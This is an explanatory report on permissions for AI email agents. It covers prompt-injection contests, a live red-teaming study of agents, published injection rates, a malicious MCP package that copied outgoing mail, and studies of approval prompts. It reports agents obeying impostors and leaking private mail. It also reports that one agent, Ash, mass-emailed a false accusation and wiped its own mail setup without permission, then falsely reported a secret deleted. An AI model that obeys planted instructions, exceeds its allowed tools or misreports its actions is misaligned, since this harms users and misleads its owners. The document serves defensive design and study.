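In the first round, participants made 370,724 attempts. Roughly 24,400 got the assistant to write exactly the right email to the right address, and the defences flagged about 21,400 of these. They missed the remaining 3,000, less than 1% of all attempts. But failed attempts carried no penalty, so teams kept trying. The table shows how many teams eventually got the forecast out of GPT-4o-mini, and how many attempts successful teams needed on average across all four levels.

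| Defence | Teams that leaked the forecast | Average attempts before first success, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | — |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | — |

Real attackers can also send hundreds of emails cheaply, but they lack some of the help contestants had. The organisers explained how the defences worked and reported after each attempt which steps had succeeded. But contestants couldn't see the assistant's replies and didn't know the exact name of the sending tool.

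The organisers strengthened the defences for the second round, and nobody beat the combined defences when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. They changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped most. This round covered only requests for summaries.

Removing the sending tool would have defeated every attack in the contest without affecting the simulated users, who never asked the assistant to send anything. This is a stronger argument for withholding permission to send than any of the success rates, because it holds however clever the attacker is.

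The contest didn't test an assistant that could only write drafts. With one, a successful attack would presumably have left a draft containing the forecast, addressed to a stranger. A user who had asked only for a summary would have good reason to be suspicious of that draft. But if she had asked for replies to 40 messages, she might not notice a 41st draft.

### Live agents that obeyed strangers

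The contest used invented mailboxes and fixed requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents real email accounts and invited 20 researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, access to a Discord server and unrestricted command-line access to its own computer. They answered routine mail themselves and were supposed to refer suspicious messages to their owners.

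The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners. One agent, Ash, gave such a person a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox where the researchers had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but disclosed all these details when the same person asked for the whole email. An agent may withhold a fact when asked for it directly but reveal it as part of something else, and a private fact can end up in a draft the same way.

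Jarvis disclosed the details over Discord, so draft-only access to email would not have helped. It would probably have helped in a later case, when a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported a fictional emergency involving a named man. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and to other people, and recipients were asking about it within minutes. If Ash had only been able to write drafts, its real owner could have found the message before anyone else saw it.

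The protection drafting offers depends on where the owner gives approval. Ash accepted the impostor because of a display name in a new private chat. If an agent takes requests and approvals from the same chat, an impostor can supply both. But a person has to be logged in to the mailbox to send a draft from the drafts folder.

Another case shows why leaving out a tool may not be enough. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting mail. After the researcher pressed it, Ash used its access to the computer to wipe its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent with a command line could similarly send email without a sending tool if its token permits sending.

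The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to spread a malicious announcement to other agents, and kept refusing other manipulation through more than 14 variations. Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of failure and didn't estimate how often each would happen. They also didn't restrict the agents' tools, so their study shows what a badly confined agent can do but doesn't compare permission tiers.

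### How often do current models obey planted instructions?

Developers now publish some success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models. The rates vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

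If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach about 98% after 20 attempts. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that attacks nearly always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. For email, the success rate over many attempts matters more than the rate for one, because a stranger can keep writing to the same inbox.

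Newer models resist prompt injection better, at least in their developers' tests. Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. But the company also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Independent tests show that some developers' models are much easier to compromise than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a tracker that tries 15 attacks on each model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the chance of compromise ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Claude models came close to Gemini's result. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model in the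 family that Ash and Jarvis used. Choosing a different model for an email agent may therefore change the risk more than adding a filter.

Gray Swan also ran a contest with government institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the contest and list email among the sources of risk. Attackers had to take over an agent and hide this from its user. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made over 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. Hiding the takeover matters for draft-only access because a user who relies on the agent's description of a draft may never open the draft.

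#### Do these rates apply to email?

Published prompt injection tests apply only loosely to email agents, because few of them involve a mailbox. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the tests that model developers had published. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on connectors, which come closest to email because they link a model to outside services. However, it used known attacks and reported a single score. Google had published no injection tests for Gemini 3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends adaptive tests and reporting results for each task as well as an overall average.

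Results can vary widely between models and between tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the email contest on models that the contestants hadn't targeted, and counted how often each model used the sending tool without authorisation. GPT-4o did so in 58% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 47%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, did so in 32%, although its rate on earlier tests was below 5%. GPT-5 did so in 22.8%, compared with at most 0.2% on other tests of agents.

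These models are now old. The researchers later had a model write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed 18% of them and GPT-5.2 only 2%. Nobody had refined those attacks after a failure, though, and the contest showed how much refining helps attackers. A low rate on a current system card is good news for Maya, but she can't tell from it how often her own email agent would obey an attacker who keeps refining failed attacks.

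All of these rates measure how often a model obeyed planted instructions. They exclude errors an agent makes without an attacker, such as addressing an email to the wrong Daniel or wrongly promising delivery by Friday.

### The tool that copied every email

A sending agent can leak mail even when the model does exactly what the user wants. In 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public software library. It let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a service companies use to send mail from their own software. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, the impostor had taken code from a legitimate project that Postmark maintains.

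The Postmark-MCP package worked as expected for 15 versions. In version 1.0.16, its author added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and lists password-reset links, invoices and internal messages among the kinds of mail it exposed. Nine days later, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, identified the package as malicious.

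It's hard to tell how much mail the author obtained. Koi, the security company that discovered the copying, writes of thousands upon thousands of stolen emails. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package. But a download doesn't show that anyone used the malicious version, and one company that did use it could have sent thousands of messages.

No prompt injection took place. The copy would have gone out even if the model had written the right message to the right person and resisted every attack in Gray Swan's tracker. An approval prompt might not have helped either. If the assistant showed Maya the message before passing it to the package, she would have approved a correct email, and the package would then have added the extra recipient.

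Draft-only access would have stopped this theft if Maya had sent the finished message from her own mail app, because the package would have had no outgoing mail to copy. A malicious drafting tool could still add a hidden recipient to the draft, but she would have a chance to see it. A tool that can read her inbox is a greater danger, since it could copy the inbox directly.

Users can also refuse automatic updates. Staying on version 1.0.15 would have protected them from the copying, but users who stay on old versions also miss fixes for flaws. Checking the publisher would have worked better in this case, because Postmark had not released the package.

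An email gateway can't inspect mail that never passes through it, but the service that sends a message must have every recipient's address, including hidden ones, and can block delivery to any of them. Koi's co-founder, Idan Dardikman, is therefore too broad in saying, as quoted by ITPro, that such tools get past every security control, including DLP rules and email gateways. Nylas has rules that block recipients, but they would have helped only if someone had already listed the thief's address. An allow-list is better suited to an unknown thief. Nylas suggests putting it in the developer's own code, before the request to send, but a malicious package that ran after that check could still add the thief as a recipient.

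### Tiers between drafting and sending

A developer can let an agent send some messages and only draft the rest. Gmail's and Outlook's ordinary sending permissions don't restrict recipients, so the restriction has to come from the tool server, the organisation's mail rules or the sending service. The table compares how five such tiers handle the failures described above.

| Tier | Stops private data reaching a stranger? | Stops a wrong or added recipient? | Stops an unsound promise? | Stops false messages in the user's name? |
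|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within a thread | Not if the stranger is in the thread | Mostly, if software fixes the recipients | No | Only to people outside the thread |
| Internal recipients only | Yes, by direct email | Outsiders only | Only to outsiders | Only to outsiders |
| Allow-listed recipients | Yes, unless a listed address passes mail on | Not if both people are on the list | Only to people not listed | Only to people not listed |
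| Rate cap | No, since one message is enough | No | No | Limits how many people receive them |
| Delayed sending | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time | If someone checks in time |

#### Replies only

Letting an agent reply but not start a conversation stops it from writing to Maya's whole address book, but it can still reply to any stranger who emails her. A malicious message could lead the agent to reply with her bank balance, and the rule would permit it. The tier works better if it covers only threads that Maya started or has already answered herself. She would then have to handle every new enquiry, which may be the work she most wanted to delegate.

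#### Internal recipients and allow-lists

An internal-only rule suits an agent that schedules meetings within a company, but it doesn't prevent harm between colleagues. Lab members were among those who received Ash's false accusation, and a rule allowing mail within the lab would not have blocked those copies. A personal Gmail account has no internal recipients, so Maya would need an allow-list instead.

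An allow-list would have blocked every successful attack in the Microsoft contest, as long as the attackers' address wasn't on it. How well it protects Maya depends on which addresses it includes. If she lists everyone she has ever written to, the agent can email a recruiter from 2019 and several shops. A mailing list or customer support address can also pass a message to people she never chose, much as EchoLeak could send data out of Copilot through an approved Microsoft service. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and ideally the list should be short enough for Maya to read.

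For an agent that has to contact new people, such as potential customers, Nylas advises developers to drop fixed recipient blocks, rely on rate caps and require a person's approval for the first message to a new domain. This keeps the number of approvals down. But millions of unrelated people share the domain gmail.com, so for personal addresses the rule should require approval for each new address.

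#### Rate caps

Caps are useful against agents that get stuck in a loop. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other on Discord, and they continued for at least nine days. Two email agents could do the same with polite acknowledgements. Draft-only access would stop such an exchange at the first unsent reply, while a cap would only slow it down.

Nylas gives 200 messages a day as an example limit and recommends an hourly cap as well, since an agent could use up a day's allowance in minutes. Its sample code sets the hourly limit at 50. That is sensible for a business, but Maya might send 15 emails on a busy day, and an agent could send three times that many in an hour without reaching the limit. The sample code also counts each send request as one message, however many recipients it has. A cap on recipients would do more to contain an email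 like Ash's.

#### Delayed sending

A delayed message is something like a draft until it goes out. If the agent's messages wait 30 minutes and Maya gets a notification for each, she can stop a bad one without having to approve the good ones. But she has to be available, and a half-hour delay doesn't help if the agent writes a message at 3 a.m. while she is asleep. A better rule would hold overnight mail until she has had time to look at it in the morning.

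The software that holds the message should be outside the agent's control, so that a planted instruction can't shorten the delay. It should also restart the delay if the agent changes the text or recipients. Some messages, such as a note that Maya is running ten minutes late, are useless after half an hour, so she would have to send those herself.

#### Limits on what the agent may say

Recipient limits don't stop the agent from making an unsound promise to a regular client, because the client is a legitimate recipient. A rate cap doesn't stop it either, and a delay helps only if Maya reads the message in time. To control promises, a developer has to limit the content. The agent could send a few fixed messages on its own, such as an acknowledgement or a list of meeting times that software takes from Maya's calendar, and leave everything else as a draft. Fixed wording also gives the agent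 little room to reveal a private fact from another thread. But the replies would sound like form letters, and Maya would still have to write or check every message that involved a price, a deadline or an apology.

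## How can attachments be controlled separately?

Developers can control attachments separately from messages only in the software around the agent, because mail providers tie files to the messages that carry them. Incoming and outgoing files need different controls because an incoming file can mislead the agent or infect a computer, while an outgoing file may reach someone who shouldn't have it.

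### No permission covers attachments alone

Google's list of Gmail scopes has no separate scope for attachments. An app can download an attachment with the scopes that let it read whole messages, such as `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.modify`, according to Google's reference page for the operation.

Microsoft Graph has the same gap. According to Microsoft, `Mail.Read` is the narrowest permission that lets an app list or download a message's attachments. Maya therefore can't use either company's permissions to let an agent read her messages but not her attachments. The sending permissions don't treat attachments separately either, so an app that is allowed to send messages can also attach files.

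A tool server can let an agent read messages without opening their attachments. When an agent fetches a message through Google's Gmail MCP server, it gets each attachment's name, type and ID but not the file, according to Google's reference. In June 2026 the server had no tool for downloading attachments. An agent could tell Maya that HR had sent a file called "Salary review" but not what her new salary was. As with draft-only access, this limit comes only from the list of tools, and a `gmail.readonly` token still permits the download.

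According to Google's reference, the server's drafting tool still didn't support outgoing attachments on 4 November, although its input format already had a field for them. The general release of 24 November may have changed this. A developer can check by requesting the server's current tool specifications.

### Incoming files, from name to contents

An agent that reads an attached PDF goes through several steps, and a developer can stop it after any of them.

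The agent first sees the file's name and type, which is enough for it to tell Maya that her accountant has sent the tax return. A name such as "Biopsy results" reveals private information by itself. The sender also chooses the name, so it can contain a planted instruction, as a subject line can. Arcade's *Gmail* documentation describes a tool that lists a message's attachments without loading their contents.

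Downloading an attachment puts a copy on the tool server or the user's computer. Malware in the file usually does nothing until a program opens it. If the user deletes an email with a passport scan attached, the agent's copy remains until someone removes it. The tool server can scan each file for known malware, refuse file types the agent never needs, and delete its copy when the task ends.

Next, a program extracts the text. A flaw in that program could let a malicious file take control of it, so the program should run in an isolated environment with no network connection and no access token. The text then goes to the model, usually on servers run by an outside company. If Maya is hiring, the text may be a CV with the home address and work history of an applicant who has never heard of that company. Software can reduce the disclosure by sending only the relevant pages. If Maya asks when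 her 60-page lease ends, the software could send only the pages that mention the lease term, but it might leave out an amendment that changes the end date in different words.

Opening the file in the application it was made for adds further risks, because a document can contain small programs or load material from the web. An agent with a command line could also run an attached program directly. Summarising a document rarely requires any of this, so a developer can let the agent work from extracted text and leave Maya to open the original herself.

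### Instructions inside documents

A malware scanner looks for harmful code, so it will usually pass a document whose only harmful content is a sentence addressed to the agent.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested such instructions in industrial documents. The models' tasks included classifying goods for customs, assessing chemical hazards and handling procurement. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. For procurement, the task most like Maya's dealings with suppliers, the rate was 62.8%.

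Attacks meant to falsify the model's output worked best in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. Permission tiers do little against these attacks, because an agent that can only read may still give Maya a false price. Making it answer in a fixed format wouldn't help, since a false price fits the format as well as the true one. She would have to check the figure against the document.

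The 65% figure shouldn't be applied directly to email agents. *LivePI* (2026) tested agents with instructions planted in several sources, including email. The email attacks succeeded in 1 to 10 of 50 cases (2% to 20%), depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't show that attachments are more dangerous than the text of a message.

Maya may not see an instruction planted in a PDF, because the file can contain text that software extracts but that isn't visible on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors for such text on 29,322 generated PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a filter that classifies text, missed many of the instructions when it received only the extracted text. Extraction discards information about where and how the text was placed in the file, and that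 information may be the only sign that something is wrong.

A detector that examined both the text and the file's structure did much better. It correctly classified 95.9% of a test set of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions and 973 harmless counterparts. In a real inbox, though, harmless files far outnumber malicious ones. If one attachment in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction, and the detector made errors equally often on both kinds of file, it would wrongly flag about 41 harmless files in every 1,000 attachments.

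It might also do worse on real documents. The harmless originals were one-page files made by a program, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim broad robustness outside the benchmark. A simpler detector got a perfect score on the main test, but further checks suggested that it relied on clues left by how the benchmark was built.

A developer can instead turn each page into an image and have software read the text from the image, so the model receives roughly what Maya would see. This should remove most hidden text, but visible instructions would still get through, and a reading error could change a figure in an invoice.

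### How a file leaves the mailbox

The most obvious way for an agent to send a file is as a new attachment. In Google's input format, the request to create a draft would contain the file's contents. Arcade's sending tool instead takes the file's location on the user's computer, and the client reads the file and adds its contents before the request goes out. The model's request doesn't include the contents, so the agent can send a file it has never read. A planted message might lead it to attach Maya's tax return from another folder, and if the approval prompt displayed only the model's request, she would see the file's location but not the document. The client can reduce the risk by letting the agent attach files only from one folder, which Maya fills herself.

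Forwarding is easier to overlook. Arcade's forwarding tool sends a message to new recipients along with its attached files, and the agent doesn't have to download or name them. If a developer removes the tools for downloading and attaching files but keeps this one, the agent can still send attachments to other people. Arcade also has a tool that saves the forward as a draft, so draft-only access gives Maya a chance to notice the files. Even without an attacker, she might ask the agent to forward a supplier's question to a customer and forget that the supplier had attached its wholesale prices. A safer tool would forward only the text unless she selected the files too.

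Mail apps generally leave the original attachments out of a reply, but they often keep the quoted text, including any links. Google's drafting tool also combines a reply with the body of the original message. If the agent adds someone to the conversation, that person may receive a link to a file meant only for the others. A reply can also carry new attachments, so a rule that allows replies but not new messages doesn't stop the agent from sending files.

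An agent that can't attach files may still be able to share them by emailing a cloud link. Google's reference for the drafting tool advises developers to upload files larger than 25 MB to Drive and put a link in the message. If a file is private, someone must first change its sharing setting, which Google's servers prompt the user to approve. But if anyone with the link can already open the file, the agent only has to send the link.

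The link may also have a different audience from the file. In November, Google let users publish an interactive view of a spreadsheet, called a canvas, at its own link. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, a user can share this view with the whole organisation even if only a smaller group can open the spreadsheet. Checking only the spreadsheet's sharing setting would therefore not show who can open the canvas.

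Unlike an attachment, a link lets Maya withdraw access later, though people keep any copies they have already made. But the file behind a link can change after she approves it.

### A release check for a contract

A release check inspects every outgoing file, whichever tool the agent uses to send it. Suppose Maya runs her business on Workspace and gets an email from someone claiming to be Daniel, her contact at a paper supplier, at an address she hasn't seen before. The sender says his address has changed and asks for a copy of the signed contract, so Maya tells the agent to send it.

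1. **Identify the exact file and version.** The agent finds a signed PDF and an earlier Word draft, in which Maya's comments mention the highest price she would pay. It selects the PDF. Separate software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the contents change. If the contract were an editable cloud document, the software would first save a fixed copy.
2. **Read the sensitivity label.** This is a mark such as "Public" or "Confidential" that a person or program has attached to the file. The contract's label limits it to Maya's company and the supplier. If it had no label, the software would treat it as confidential.
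3. **Run the DLP rules.** They find Maya's bank account number. Contracts often contain one, so the rules flag the file without blocking it.
4. **Compare the file with the recipient.** The software checks the new address against the supplier's details and earlier messages. All of Daniel's previous mail came from a different domain, so the software holds the contract.
5. **Show Maya the file and the recipient.** She sees the PDF itself, its label, the DLP flag and the full address, with a warning that the address is new. She phones Daniel on the number she already had, because a thief could have supplied the number in the email.
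6. **Send only the approved version.** If Daniel confirms the change, Maya approves the file and the address together. The sending software computes the fingerprint again and refuses to send if the file or the recipient has changed.

If Daniel hasn't changed his address, the contract isn't sent. The DLP rules alone wouldn't have protected it, because they would have flagged it even if Maya had been sending it to the real Daniel. Comparing the request with his earlier mail revealed the problem. The agent couldn't have confirmed that the new address was genuine by writing to it. Writing to the old address would be better, but a thief who had broken into that mailbox could reply from it.

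The token that permits sending should stay with the software that runs the check, so that the agent can't bypass it.

Google's DLP checks and approval prompts cover several of these steps. Help Net Security's report on them doesn't mention comparing a new address with earlier correspondence, so a developer may have to add that comparison. A link needs the same check as an attachment, and the software must also establish who can open it.

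### Who labels the files

Labels help only if most sensitive files have the right one, and few people label every document they write. In November, Google made AI classification of Drive files generally available, so administrators can describe in plain language how Gemini should label files. According to Releasebot, when the system has applied just one label, users with permission to change it now get buttons to accept or edit it. Someone who knows the document can then correct a mistake, although a busy employee may accept the label without thinking.

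Email attachments may lack labels even when files in Drive have them. A supplier's contract may arrive without one, and a label stored in Drive may not stay with a copy that someone downloads and attaches. So the release check needs a rule for unlabelled files. Holding all of them is safest, but if most of Maya's files have no label, the agent will have to ask her about most attachments.

An organisation can also encrypt its most sensitive files. In November Google began beta testing a feature that automatically applies client-side encryption to confidential Drive files, using keys the organisation controls. An agent without the key couldn't read or summarise such a file, even if its token let it download one. Google's planned option to block outside agents from chosen emails and files will build on its existing DLP and encryption features, according to Help Net Security.

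### What DLP misses

DLP rules work best on data with a recognisable form, such as payment card numbers. They are less reliable at detecting something like a plan to close an office, which may contain no unusual word or number. They may also miss text in a photograph of a page or a password-protected file. An agent can bypass a rule without anyone intending it if it summarises a confidential contract in the body of an email instead of attaching it. The summary has no label and may share few phrases with the original, but it could still reveal to a competitor what Maya pays for paper.

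Rules based only on an attachment's content also can't determine whether the recipient should have it. A payslip contains the same kinds of data whether it is sent to the right employee or the wrong one.

Stricter rules catch more leaks but stop more legitimate mail. Suppose a company's agents send 500 files a day and the rules wrongly stop 2% of them. Someone then has to review those ten files, and at ten minutes each, the company spends 100 minutes a day on false alarms. A late contract may cost the company more than the reviewer's time. Employees who get tired of waiting may send files from personal accounts, where the company's rules don't apply.

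Help Net Security's report on Google's agent controls gives no rates for missed leaks or false alarms, and one company's rates might not apply to another. An organisation can estimate its own by running the rules on a month of past mail without blocking anything, then having someone check a sample of the files the rules flagged and a sample of those they passed. The sample of passed files has to be much larger, because a few hundred may not include a single leak.

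## Do approval prompts protect users, and what do they cost?

Approval prompts stop some harmful actions, but users approve many others. In two 2026 experiments that included email tasks, participants let through between 24% and 60% of the actions they should have refused, depending on how the system requested approval. Prompts also take time, which leads some users to switch them off.

### What a person needs to see

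A request can look harmless even when approving it breaks the user's own rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the sending tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt showing only those facts gives the user no reason to refuse.

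Hossain and colleagues conclude that an approval prompt should quote the user's original restriction word for word. It should show the tool, file and recipient that the software will use, taken from the software's records rather than the agent's description. It should also state the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, link to the evidence, and point out anything the records don't cover.

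Google's electricity-bill example shows how this would work for an ordinary email. Suppose Gemini has drafted the message to the utility company and is about to send it.

| Part of the prompt | Too vague to judge | Enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "Your electricity company" | Every full address, including copies and hidden copies, with new addresses marked |
| Text | "A question about your bill" | The whole message, including any earlier mail quoted underneath |
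| Files | "1 attachment" | The file itself, ready to open, and where its contents came from |
| Reason | "To resolve your billing problem" | The user's request in their own words, and the emails and pages the agent read before proposing the message |

Hidden copies matter because the user can't find them by reading the message. The reason matters because it can reveal an attack that the other three parts don't. For example, if Maya asked only why her bill was high, and the agent tries to send her account number to an address it found in a promotional email, the source of that address should worry her.

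The agent's reason for acting is the hardest part of an approval prompt to get right. Software can record what an agent read, but it can't reliably determine which sentence led the model to act. As a precaution, the system that Hossain and colleagues built records everything an agent used as input as a possible source for each file it creates, even if nothing was copied. After a long session, that list could be too long to help.

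#### Does a fuller prompt work?

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
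| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it's less clear that rearranging the information helped. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect of rearranging it ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version of the prompt.

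Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although half the requests they saw were harmful. Real users see harmful requests far less often, so they have less reason to stay alert.

### Once, for a session or always

One-time approval covers a single action. Session approval covers the same kind of action until the conversation ends, and "always" approval covers it until the user changes the setting. In Claude's Gmail connector, users can set each tool to Always allow, Needs approval or Block, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*.

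Suppose Maya wants to email her accountant eight receipts separately. If she approves sending for the whole session at the first prompt, she avoids the other seven. But if that approval covers every use of the sending tool, it also lets the agent email a stranger 20 minutes later, after reading a planted message. A safer approval would cover only receipts sent to the accountant's address. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes Conleash, a system that works roughly this way, reusing an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

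"Always" is riskier because it covers the agent's responses to mail that hasn't arrived yet. Engadget advises people to start by requiring approval and loosen that once they are comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. This is a reasonable test of the agent's writing, but after a month of good replies Maya would still know little about how the agent would respond to a planted message, because she may not have received one.

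Software that decides on the user's behalf can also apply an earlier approval too broadly. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the classifier allowed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to the new action.

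### Do people read the prompts?

People often overlooked permission requests before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs almost automatically when they look like familiar boilerplate. But people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

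The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, which is used for coding, not email. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them (approval fatigue). But an approval rate alone can't establish that, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were harmful.

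In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results may not carry over to email. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, whereas Maya cares about her own clients. A dangerous command can also be harder to recognise than an email to the wrong person. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job, which may be why people look at them more carefully. Anthropic published these figures while announcing that auto mode would replace most prompts,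 so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

Users also rely on prompts less as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they have stopped checking each step in advance and now step in when something goes wrong.

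That can work for code, which a programmer can often restore from an earlier version, but not for an email that has already gone out.

Some people switch prompts off because there are so many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

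### Studies of everyday agents

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 205 people in the US were asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as an email or travel-booking service. They could allow or refuse, either once or always. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that some of the data might be unnecessary.

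For an email tool used at work, participants chose to allow sharing once in 53.6% of cases and always in 27.7%. They refused once in 8.3% and permanently in 10.4%. Across all the tools, sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. When participants mistakenly thought the assistant needed data it asked for, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive information, and withheld Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases even when the task required them.

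In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 300 participants drafted their own responses and compared them with an agent's. The agent's responses revealed more private information, but 48.0% of participants preferred them or thought both were equally good. Relying on those choices would have raised the rate of leaks from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how often the agent's response was used when participants rated the two equally. The agents were older than today's, but the finding matters for approval prompts because users can overlook a fact that shouldn't be in an email when the email is well written.

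People do even worse when the agent itself misleads them. In the experiments in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. This is a good reason to build the approval prompt from the software's own records.

#### Rules that the user writes in advance

Yan tested whether people could avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. The study had 113 participants, none with a professional software background, who supervised an agent doing everyday tasks over a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing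 private information.

The third group received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the group that reviewed everything. But Yan found that it blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving each action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. It didn't reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

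The main reason is that people put off most decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then often approved actions they hadn't requested. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's counts imply that the third group faced 245 unwanted actions and let 60% of them through. The difference of 20.1 points suggests that people who reviewed every action let through about 40%. They had to make only 18 decisions, and nobody was trying to trick them. The study compared complete designs, so it can't explain why people who had written rules approved more of the unwanted actions. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

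#### Predicting the user's answer

An assistant could also learn from Maya's earlier decisions and answer some prompts for her. Wu and colleagues built a model that combines a person's past choices with those of similar people. It predicted participants' decisions correctly 85.1% of the time, and its high-confidence predictions were correct 94.4% of the time. With no history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, but one to four earlier answers improved that considerably.

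If the model were equally accurate on 60 decisions a day, it would get about nine wrong. A wrong approval could expose a private letter, which is more serious than the nuisance of a wrong refusal. An assistant could decide only when the model was confident and ask Maya about the rest, but about one in 18 confident predictions was still wrong.

A more basic limitation is that the model predicts what people would choose, which may differ from what is safe. None of Wu's participants answered appropriately about every item of data, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. A model that copied Maya's habits perfectly would also copy her mistakes. The study also covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict which emails she would want to send or delete.

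### What 60 actions a day would cost

Suppose Maya's business has a few employees and her agent takes 60 actions on a working day. It searches for or reads messages 35 times, labels or archives mail 10 times, writes five drafts and sends 10 messages. Four of the sent messages go to people outside the business, and one of the six internal messages has a file attached.

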